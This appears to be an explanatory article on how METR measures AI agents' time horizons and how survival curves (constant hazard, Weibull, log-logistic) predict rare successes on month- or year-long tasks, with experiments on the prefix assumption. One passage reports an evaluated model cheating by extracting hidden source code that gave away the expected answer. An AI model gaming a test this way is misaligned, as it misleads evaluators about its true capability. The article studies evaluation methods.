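# Estimating rare successes of AI agents on very long tasks, and what they say about autonomous research risk

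## What is a rare long-task success, and how is success on long tasks measured?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person guiding each step. Evaluators measure a task's length by its human time, which is how long a skilled human needs to complete it. Current agents finish most short tasks and fail most very long ones. An agent's success curve gives its probability of completing a task as a function of the task's human time. The tail of the curve covers the long tasks on which the agent succeeds in a few per cent of attempts or fewer. A rare success is a genuine completion in the tail, of a task or a class of tasks that the agent nearly always fails.

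Such successes are worthless for many purposes. A company gains nothing from an agent that closes its monthly accounts correctly one time in a hundred. But some projects need to succeed only once. Suppose an agent completes a project in one attempt out of a hundred, and the project would take an expert a month, such as finding a cheaper way to train language models or building a working attack on widely used software. The 99 failures use computing time and perhaps risk discovery, but if somebody can pick out the successful result, its owner can copy and use it as if the agent had never failed.

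Published figures mostly leave out how often agents succeed on very long tasks. They usually give a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent's success rate falls to a stated probability, nearly always 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours completes about half of the 12-hour tasks it tries. This doesn't determine how often it would complete a month-long task, and two agents with the same 50% horizon could differ on that rate by a factor of ten.

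### How METR collects the data

The standard method comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 are single steps in a software developer's work, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and take a human between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, from HCAST, take a human from a minute to about 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are open-ended machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

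A long task here is one coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's explanation of its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives debugging a complex system as its typical multi-hour task, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

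METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, under the same instructions as the agents, and times them. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the n-th root of the product of the n times. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. A single very slow worker raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The RE-Bench tasks keep their fixed rating of eight hours.

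This calculation excludes the many failed attempts. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), 286 of roughly 460 attempts at the longer tasks passed the screening. If half the engineers gave up on a task, its time is therefore based only on the half who finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the failures taken into account. The agents' horizons rose by 28–47%, while the rate at which horizons grow from one generation of agents to the next changed by less than 10%.

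Where METR has no usable timing for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. It did this for 21 tasks in the original suite. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who refitted METR's data, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks in the enlarged suite rely on such estimates.

All these times are for people who are new to the problem. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to do repair jobs in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. A 12-hour task is best thought of as one that would take a competent freelancer 12 hours when new to the job, while an insider might finish it in an afternoon.

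Each agent then attempts each task several times from a fresh start, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. The original study used about eight attempts per task, and METR later used six. A program scores each attempt. Some tasks are pass or fail, while others yield a graded score, such as how fast a piece of code runs, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. For the RE-Bench tasks, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

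Two features of this scoring matter for measuring rare successes. Partial progress on hard tasks usually counts as zero, so an agent that gets most of the way through a long project scores the same as one that achieves nothing. An agent can also pass a task by cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. If an agent honestly solves 1% of some class of tasks and cheats undetected on another 1%, its measured success rate is twice the true one. If it honestly solves 50%, the same amount of undetected cheating raises the measured rate only to 51%.

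### The success curve and the p-horizon

The last step is to fit a curve through the passes and fails. Kwa and colleagues use logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on some quantity, here the logarithm of human time. Written out, the success curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time of the task. The fitting procedure chooses the two numbers h and β, for each agent, so as to make the observed results as probable as possible. It gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate.

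The number h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so S is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, are (h/t)^β. Doubling the length of a task therefore halves the odds when β = 1 and cuts them to a quarter when β = 2.

To find the horizon at any other probability p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t. From p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) it follows that (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and so

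t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

This is the p-horizon. For an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 1, the bracket at p = 0.8 is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25 = 3 hours. At p = 0.01 the bracket is 99, so the 1% horizon is 1,188 hours, or about seven months of full-time human work.

The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so if the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, the 20% horizon is four times h. Its tail is therefore fully determined by the two numbers fitted to all the data, most of which come from much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of β from 1 down to about 0.77. For the 12-hour agent, moving β across that range reduces the 80% horizon only from three hours to two, but raises the 1% horizon from 1,188 hours to more than 4,500.

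The tail depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate precisely. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, reported that the logistic fit is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks and tends to be too shallow. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Failing a few tasks that last seconds flattens an agent's curve, which raises its estimated chance of completing a month-long project. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a single β shared by all agents predicted held-out results better than a separate β for each, on 11 of 12 measures. Some of the apparent differences in steepness may therefore be noise.

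Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve S(t) as the chance of success on a task drawn at random from all those with human time t, so it averages over tasks as well as over repeated attempts. A value of 1% could mean that the agent completes every such task once in a hundred tries, or that it completes one task in a hundred every time and the others never. METR's data fall between these two cases. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest on only some attempts.

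### Horizons in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days) across models released from 2019 to early 2025. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon has grown faster since then. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long.

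In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues judge that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The "work week" is a journalist's round figure, useful for little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

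If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and β = 1, the success rate is about 19% on a one-month task (167 working hours) and about 2% on a task of a full working year. The 1% horizon would be close to two working years. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that the 50% horizon would reach one month around mid-2029, and wrote that they could not rule out that a system with such a horizon would be transformative, "including the ability for catastrophic harm". Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach one month in mid-2027.

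The trend also affects how long a rare success stays rare. When success is rare and β = 1, the success rate is nearly proportional to the horizon h, so it roughly doubles each time the horizon doubles. Going from 1% to 50% on a given task requires the horizon to grow 99-fold, which is between six and seven doublings, or about two years at the recent pace. If the trend holds and the curve has the right shape, an evaluator who could reliably measure these low success rates would see what agents will do routinely about two years later.

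Both conditions are uncertain, and the figures apply only to the kind of work METR tests, chiefly software tasks that are scored automatically. The November update added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and a month of real research requires a good deal of such judgment.

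The 40 hours in a 40-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, not the time an agent spends working on its own. The fit ignores the agent's running time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, often writing in a single step a program that a person would build up by trial and error. An agent might therefore complete a one-month project in days, and a hundred attempts could run at the same time.

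### Two readings of the same curve

One way to understand the success curve is as a survival curve, like those medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. On this reading, an agent works on a task until it makes a mistake from which it does not recover, and S(t) is the probability that it lasts through t hours' worth of human work. Longer tasks are harder because they give the agent more chances to make such a mistake. METR's formula is a standard survival curve called the log-logistic. A constant risk of failure per hour would give a curve with a much thinner tail. This reading is partly speculative, since METR records whether each run passed but not the point at which a failed run went wrong.

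The other comes from the theory of educational testing, which Kwa and colleagues name as their inspiration. In that theory, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. In METR's formula, log h represents ability, log t represents difficulty, and β sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between them. Examiners normally estimate a question's difficulty from which pupils get it right. METR sets difficulty in advance from the time humans take, so its results are in hours rather than points on an abstract scale.

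On the survival reading, an agent fails at a month-long project because the work contains so many chances to go wrong. On the testing reading, length matters only because long tasks tend to be difficult, so an agent might reliably complete a project that would take a human a month but contains nothing hard for the agent, such as translating a large program from one programming language into another.

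## What do survival curves predict far beyond the 50% horizon?

On the survival reading, the success curve S(t) is a survival function. Its counterpart is the hazard, the rate at which an agent that has not yet failed fails during the next unit of human time. If 500 of 1,000 runs survive to hour 12, and 20 of those 500 fail in the following hour, the hazard at hour 12 is about 4% per hour. In symbols,

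hazard(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

where S′(t) is the slope of the survival function. Either function can be worked out from the other, so anyone who states a success rate for a 1,000-hour task is also stating how the hazard behaves over a thousand hours of work. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Beyond that point the prediction comes from the shape of the curve, and analysts have proposed three shapes: a constant hazard, a Weibull curve and METR's own log-logistic.

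### A constant hazard

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed the simplest survival curve, which has a constant hazard. It follows from treating a task as a series of steps where failing any one ends the attempt.

Divide the task into n steps, each worth d hours of human work. Suppose the agent fails each step with probability ε, independently of the others, and that one failed step ruins the whole task. The agent then completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. A task of t hours has t/d steps, so

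S(t) = (1 − ε)^(t/d)

The 50% horizon h is the length at which this equals one half, which means (1 − ε)^(h/d) = 1/2. Raising both sides to the power t/h gives (1 − ε)^(t/d) = (1/2)^(t/h), and therefore

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The formula no longer contains the step length or the error rate, so it doesn't matter whether an hour's work is treated as one step, six ten-minute steps, or steps of unequal length. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life.

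An agent with a 12-hour horizon completes 72 ten-minute steps half the time, which requires a failure rate of about 0.96% per step. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same chain of steps to show why small gains in reliability produce large gains in horizon. If ε is the failure rate per step, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability q is approximately −ln(q)/ε, so halving ε doubles the horizon for any q.

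Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The essay *AI 'time horizons' are mostly not about time* gives the example of an agent with a one-hour half-life, which would complete a 24-hour task once in about sixteen million attempts. METR's log-logistic formula with β = 1 gives the same agent a success rate of 4%.

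Ord drew exponential curves over METR's chart of six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the log-logistic ones, better for some agents and worse for others. He reported no formal comparison and called for one. The exponential curve, which assumes a constant hazard, predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this within the margin of error, but a log-logistic curve with β = 1 gives exactly 0.25.

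He also pointed out that a steadily shrinking hazard would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. Any curve that keeps its shape while h grows would also explain this, so the similar pace doesn't favour a constant hazard in particular.

A constant hazard fitted the human results worse. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard predicts that they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

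### A hazard that falls with progress

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how long components last. Its survival function is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ, the Weibull shape, sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1). When κ = 1 it is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. A value above 1 means the hazard rises, as with a machine wearing out, and a value below 1 means it falls. At κ = 0.7 the hazard halves each time the agent gets ten times further. The formula is easier to compare with the others when written in terms of the 50% horizon:

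S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

Hamilton's estimates of κ are between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). In February, Ord dropped his earlier hypothesis in response to these estimates, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. If he is right, agents succeed more often than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter tasks.

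Ord puts the agents' values of κ at around 0.6 and notes that they barely changed as models improved. Progress had stretched the curve to longer tasks while hardly changing its shape. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. A lower κ, closer to that of humans, would produce this pattern, but the model's estimated κ was much like the other agents'. He suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model.

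These predictions all come from a curve fitted across many tasks. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the fitted hazard fall even if the hazard is constant within each task.

### Three curves through one horizon

The table gives success rates for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The rates are calculated under a constant hazard, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 and a log-logistic curve with β = 1. A 160-hour task is about a month of full-time work, and a 2,000-hour task is about a year.

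| Human time of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 71% | 65% | 67% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 0.01% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 2,000 hours | effectively zero | a probability of about 10^−11 | 0.6% |
| 1% horizon | 80 hours | 180 hours | 1,190 hours |

For the 160-hour row, t/h is 160/12, or 13.3. The constant-hazard curve predicts a success rate of 2^(−13.3), about one in ten thousand. The Weibull curve predicts 2^(−6.1), or 1.4%, since 13.3^0.7 is 6.1. The log-logistic curve predicts 1/(1 + 13.3), or 7%.

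Between 6 and 24 hours the Weibull and log-logistic curves are never more than two percentage points apart. On the month-long task they differ by a factor of five, and the log-logistic rate is about 700 times the constant-hazard rate. For somebody deciding whether to run a hundred attempts at a month-long project, these are very different situations. On average the attempts would yield seven successes on the log-logistic curve and one or two on the Weibull. With a constant hazard there would be about a 1% chance of getting any. (As before, these are averages over all tasks of that length.)

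The choice of curve also changes how much warning a rare success gives. For the success rate on a task to rise from 1% to 50%, the horizon must grow 99-fold on the log-logistic curve, about 15-fold on the Weibull, and less than 7-fold with a constant hazard. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that growth takes two years, 14 months and 10 months, respectively.

### Why the tails separate

It helps to count halvings. Any success rate can be written as one half raised to some power, and that power is the number of times the rate has halved from 100%. At the 50% horizon all three curves have halved once. Past it, they accumulate halvings at different speeds:

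- Under a constant hazard the number of halvings is t/h, so it grows in proportion to the length of the task. This gives an exponential tail.
- On the Weibull curve the number is (t/h)^κ. With κ below 1 it grows more slowly than the task does, and the result is a stretched-exponential tail.
- On the log-logistic curve it is log₂(1 + (t/h)^β), which far out is close to β × log₂(t/h). The curve adds about β halvings each time the task doubles in length, which makes the success rate fall as a power of t, a power-law tail.

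At 160 hours, the three curves predict 13.3, 6.1 and 3.8 halvings of the success rate. The constant-hazard and log-logistic curves are 9.5 halvings apart, so their predicted success rates differ by a factor of about 700. At 2,000 hours, the three curves predict 167, 36 and 7.4 halvings. Each extra halving between two curves doubles the ratio of their success rates, so a disagreement of a few percentage points near the horizon can become one of many orders of magnitude far beyond it.

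Once success is rare, the curves differ widely in how far it falls when task length doubles. If an agent completes 1% of tasks of some length, it would complete 0.01% of tasks twice as long under a constant hazard, 0.06% under the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7, and 0.5% under the log-logistic curve with β = 1.

The predicted success rate on very long tasks depends almost as much on the shape parameter κ as on the family of curves. With the horizon fixed at 12 hours, the predicted rate on the 160-hour task falls from 3.8% at κ = 0.6 to 0.08% at κ = 0.9, which is Hamilton's range for leading models. At the human value of κ = 0.37, it would be 16%, and the rate on the year-long task would be 1%, which is higher than the log-logistic figure in the table.

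The log-logistic curve is just as sensitive to β. Zhao's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 664 minutes and a β of about 0.61, which implies a 4% success rate on year-long tasks and a 1% horizon of more than ten working years. It would be a mistake to take these figures at face value, because METR warns that failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curves too shallow.

### Simplicity and fit

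Ord originally favored a constant hazard largely because it is simpler. The exponential has one free parameter and the log-logistic has two, so if they fit about equally well, the exponential is the better default. He called it a null hypothesis and expected another approach to beat it eventually. Hamilton's values of κ are good evidence that a different model is better, at least for describing METR's results across tasks, so the constant-hazard column in the table is probably too pessimistic.

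The Weibull and log-logistic curves each have two parameters, so neither is simpler, and they fit the data about as well as each other. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fit slightly better, while in METR's own comparison the two predicted held-out results about equally well. But Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He adds that the curves also differ widely at the short end, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and that the data do not show which to prefer.

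METR (2026) cautions that even its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon. A reasonable estimate from the two surviving curves is that the 12-hour agent would succeed on roughly 1% to 7% of month-long tasks. Uncertainty in the shape parameters widens that range in both directions. For year-long tasks, the curves differ by more than eight orders of magnitude, so they provide no usable estimate.

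### What each curve implies about mistakes

More than one survival curve fits the data near the 50% horizon, so it matters whether a plausible account of how agents fail would produce one curve and not another.

The chain of steps is such an explanation for the constant hazard. Ord took the apparent fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The evidence for poor recovery is weaker than it seems because, as *AI 'time horizons' are mostly not about time* points out, a step can count as passed even if the agent got it wrong at first and then fixed it. The hazard then reflects only the mistakes that the agent never repairs. Compared with an agent that repairs no mistakes, one that repairs nine in ten has a tenth of the hazard and ten times the horizon, but its curve is still exponential.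 Recovery changes the shape of the curve only if the chance of an unrepaired mistake changes as the agent progresses through the task.

The same essay describes a slightly different mechanism, in which human time is a proxy for the number of distinct requirements in a task, and the hazard is the share of requirements that the agent cannot meet. Longer tasks fail more often because they are more likely to include such a requirement. The author notes that a long task would be easier than its length suggests if it repeated the same few activities or offered several routes to the goal, but that planning and coordinating the parts might become harder as the task grows.

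A Weibull shape below 1 implies that fatal mistakes become rarer the further an agent gets. This is plausible for many projects. A programmer who has misunderstood the assignment or chosen an unworkable design often finds out early, and one who has a tested, half-finished system can return to it when something breaks. These are reasons to expect the hazard to fall, but not to expect it to fall as a fixed power of progress or to keep falling at that rate for a thousand hours.

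Jacob Hilton offers a mechanism for the log-logistic curve in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. (A Bradley–Terry model describes contests in which each player's odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' strengths.) His idea is that a long task contains more subtasks and is therefore more likely to contain a very hard one, and that the hardest subtask decides the outcome. To model this, give the task a number of random draws, n_T, proportional to its length, and give the agent n_M draws from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's highest. Among all n_M + n_T draws, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent succeeds with probability

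n_M / (n_M + n_T)

With n_T proportional to t, this is METR's formula with β = 1.

The account predicts that fitted slopes will be close to 1 for every model. Hilton tested this with METR's code and found values from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01 and humans at 0.56. Most were a little below 1, which he attributed to noise in the measured task lengths, since noise flattens the slope. Later models fit the prediction less well. Zhao's figures for METR's enlarged suite imply slopes of about 0.79 for GPT-5, 0.69 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. Noise and failures on easy tasks could explain some of the drop, but β = 1 is no longer a good summary of the fits.

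In a reply to Hilton, Ord found it odd to compare only the two highest draws. He suggested it would be more natural for the agent to face the subtasks one after another, each with its own chance of success, but he did not know what curve that would produce. Hilton agreed that his model leaves out the possibility of failing on a subtask that is easier than the hardest one, just as he thought a constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors. He thought the ideal model would probably have longer tasks contain both more subtasks and harder ones, but that the data were too noisy to fit it.

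The fitted curves imply different hazards, or rates of fatal mistakes, late in a long project. Under a constant hazard, the 12-hour agent makes a fatal mistake about once per 17 hours' worth of work throughout the project. On the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7, the rate falls to about once per 54 hours by hour 160 and once per 115 hours by hour 2,000. On the log-logistic curve with β = 1, the hazard is 1/(h + t), so it falls from once per 12 hours at the start to once per 172 hours by hour 160 and once per 2,012 hours by hour 2,000. For the 0.6% figure to be right, an agent that has survived a year's worth of work must be making fatal mistakes at less than a hundredth of its starting rate.

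Combining the two mechanisms, as Hilton suggests, would therefore matter a great deal for very long tasks. Suppose an agent follows the log-logistic curve but also has a constant 0.1% risk, per hour of human work, of an unrelated and irreparable accident, such as deleting its own results. On a 12-hour task, this lowers the success rate from 50% to 49.4%, a change far too small to notice when METR's uncertainty about a horizon is often a factor of two in each direction. On a 2,000-hour task, it lowers the success rate from 0.6% to 0.08%. If the risk were 1% per hour, the success rate would still be 44% on the 12-hour task but would fall to about one in a hundred billion on the 2,000-hour task.

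## Do agents become more reliable as a task goes on, or do tasks differ?

Hamilton's values of κ, all below 1, describe how the hazard changes across METR's whole suite. Ord read them as describing individual tasks, writing that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that has completed 100 hours' worth of a project without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start. METR's data do not show this directly, because nobody measured an agent's hazard at both hour 5 and hour 100 of the same task. The fitted curve compares short tasks with long ones, so differences in difficulty between tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall.

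### A falling hazard made of constant ones

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, explain the effect with released prisoners. The reoffending rate falls with time since release, but this can happen without any individual's risk falling. The prisoners may include one group with a high constant risk and another with a low one. The high-risk people reoffend early, so low-risk people make up more and more of those who have not yet reoffended.

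Their numbers can also be applied to agents. Suppose 80% of tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 6% per hour of human work, and the other 20% are easy, with a constant hazard of 1%. At the start, the average hazard is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%, or 5% per hour. By hour 50 most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so only a quarter of the surviving runs are on hard tasks, and the average hazard is 2.2%. By hour 75 it is 1.4%. The arithmetic is the same when tasks differ in length, provided the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. Fitting one curve to all the results would show a steeply falling hazard, even though the hazard on each task is constant.

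The mixture also has a much thicker tail than a single constant hazard. This agent's 50% horizon is about 15 hours. If every task had the same constant hazard, the agent would complete about 0.06% of 160-hour tasks. With the mixture it completes 4%, and almost all of those are easy ones.

Statisticians call an unobserved multiplier on the hazard a frailty. Here a hard task has six times the frailty of an easy one of the same length. Engineers met the same problem in pooled records of air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aircraft. The pooled failure rate seemed to fall over time, but Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, reports that each aircraft taken separately had a constant rate. In a footnote to his original half-life paper, Ord warned that averaging over tasks with different constant hazards would produce a thicker tail than an exponential.

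Tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for agents. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes two repair tasks in Django, a widely used web framework, that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Mixing easy and hard tasks therefore certainly contributes to the falling hazard, but it is not clear whether it explains the whole decline.

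### What one success curve can reveal

Zhao worked out how much the success curve alone can say about the hazard within a task. The model gives each task a frailty Z and a within-task Weibull shape k, so that the agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale. The shape k is the same for every task, while Z varies from task to task but has the same distribution at every length. It works like κ, except that k describes the hazard within a single task, while Hamilton's κ describes the average over all tasks. The two need not be equal.

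Zhao's first result is that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could be a mixture of constant hazards. For β = 1 the mixture is simple. Let each task have its own constant hazard λ, and let the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that low hazards are common and very high ones are rare. The average success rate is then

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · h e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

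with the integral running over all positive λ. This is METR's formula, so the average hazard falls exactly as it does on the log-logistic curve, but here the agent makes fatal mistakes at an unchanging rate on every task. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the runs that survive to hour 160 are mostly on tasks with very low hazards.

A hazard that rises within each task can produce the curve too. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with parameter β is compatible with every within-task shape k of β or more, and with none below it. The same holds for a Weibull curve and its κ. There is a lower limit on k but no upper one because mixing tasks of different difficulty always removes the hard tasks from the survivors first. This makes the average hazard fall faster, or rise more slowly, than the hazard within tasks, so the average must fall whenever the hazard within tasks falls.

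Ord's κ of about 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6. The hazard within tasks might be falling, constant or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, and a Weibull fit to the results still gave κ = 0.53. Ord changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, but a constant hazard would also produce such values if tasks differed enough. A more precise success curve would not distinguish between these explanations, since they all predict the same curve.

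### Running the same task twice

The agreement between an agent's repeated attempts at a task contains information that the success curve lacks. Consider pass^2, the probability that two runs of a task both succeed. If the runs are independent, this is the square of p for each task:

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the probability of completing a single task that is 2^(1/k) times as long and has the same frailty. Averaging over all frailties gives

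pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

On a chart where each step along the horizontal axis doubles the task length, the curve for two successes is the ordinary success curve shifted left by 1/k steps. An analyst can therefore find k by measuring the distance between the curves and taking its reciprocal.

Under a constant hazard (k = 1), the distance is one doubling, because surviving two separate 12-hour runs is exactly as hard as surviving one 24-hour run. The agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1 completes half of all 12-hour tasks. If it attempts each task twice and k = 1, both runs succeed on a third of the tasks, which matches its success rate on 24-hour tasks. If k = 2, both succeed on 41%. If the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others, both would succeed on 50%.

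More agreement between runs of the same task is a sign that tasks differ a lot. The more they differ, the more of the fall in average hazard comes from mixing, which implies a higher k. If mixing alone would produce a steeper fall than the one in the data, the hazard within tasks must be rising. Testing whether the hazard within tasks rises or falls does not require the Weibull form. Zhao proves that if the average hazard within a task never grows with the amount of work done, the two curves are at least one doubling apart everywhere.

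### The prefix assumption

This argument has a gap. Runs of the same task have the same length, so the method still relies on comparing 20-hour tasks with shorter ones to estimate reliability at hour 20. That comparison is valid only if the first ten hours of a 20-hour task are as hard as a complete ten-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of ten-hour tasks and 40% of 20-hour tasks. One possibility is that 80% of its runs on the longer tasks survive the first ten hours and half of those fail in the second ten, so the hazard roughly triples halfway through. Another possibility is that the longer tasks are harder from the start, so 63% of runs survive the first half and 63% of those survive the second. This also gives 40%, but the hazard is constant within each task and roughly twice as high in long tasks as in short ones.

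These cases produce identical end-of-task results, and Zhao proves that, with few exceptions, no statistical method can use those results to tell them apart, however many runs it uses. If success falls with length, one can always draw a single survival curve through the success rates, so a model that assumes every short task is the opening of a longer one fits perfectly. The data can refute this assumption in special cases, such as an agent that did better on longer tasks. Another would be an agent that always solved half the short tasks and never solved the rest, but solved each long task in half of its runs. If long tasks make their own early steps harder, success falls more steeply with length, but the results still look compatible with the assumption.

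Testing this requires a checkpoint, a record of whether the agent was still on course after the same early steps in a short task and a long one.

### Four experiments with a checkpoint

Zhao built such a test from arithmetic. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies its last result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other, and it must report every value. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. Each of the four experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs of each problem at each length. Zhao wrote down the design and the main analyses before collecting the results but did not file them with an outside registry.

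In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model from Alibaba, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended at step 24. When the task continued to step 48, it got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 runs, which is 15.5 percentage points lower (95% interval 10.7 to 20.1). The model did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems and better on 17.

The prefix assumption failed in every experiment. In the second, the gaps were 14.0 and 12.8 points under two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and in the third the gap was 9.5 points. The fourth used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with tasks of 48 and 96 steps because it made too few mistakes on shorter ones. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps. In 69 of the 800 long runs, the model gave no readable answer, which counted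 as failure. If all 69 had got the first 48 steps right, the gap would still be at least 22.8 points.

The extra difficulty came largely from the longer input. In the third experiment, giving Qwen3-8B lists of 48 numbers while asking for only the first 24 values lowered its success by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values changed it by a further 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. An added instruction in some versions offset part of the total. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), too few to cause the trouble models have with very long documents. The model may have lost its place more often in the longer lists. It also wrote 1.4 times as much text when given them, which could have lowered its success too, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half the gap, and asking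 for more steps also had a clear effect.

The checkpoints also allow a test within a single run, without the prefix assumption. If a task's average hazard does not rise, the chance of surviving 48 steps is at least the square of the chance of surviving 24. Qwen3-8B fell short of that square by 50 to 63 percentage points on average, and gpt-oss-20b fell short by 13 points in the 96-step version of the test. So on at least some problems, the models failed faster in the second half than in the first. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its failure rate returned to about that of a short task.

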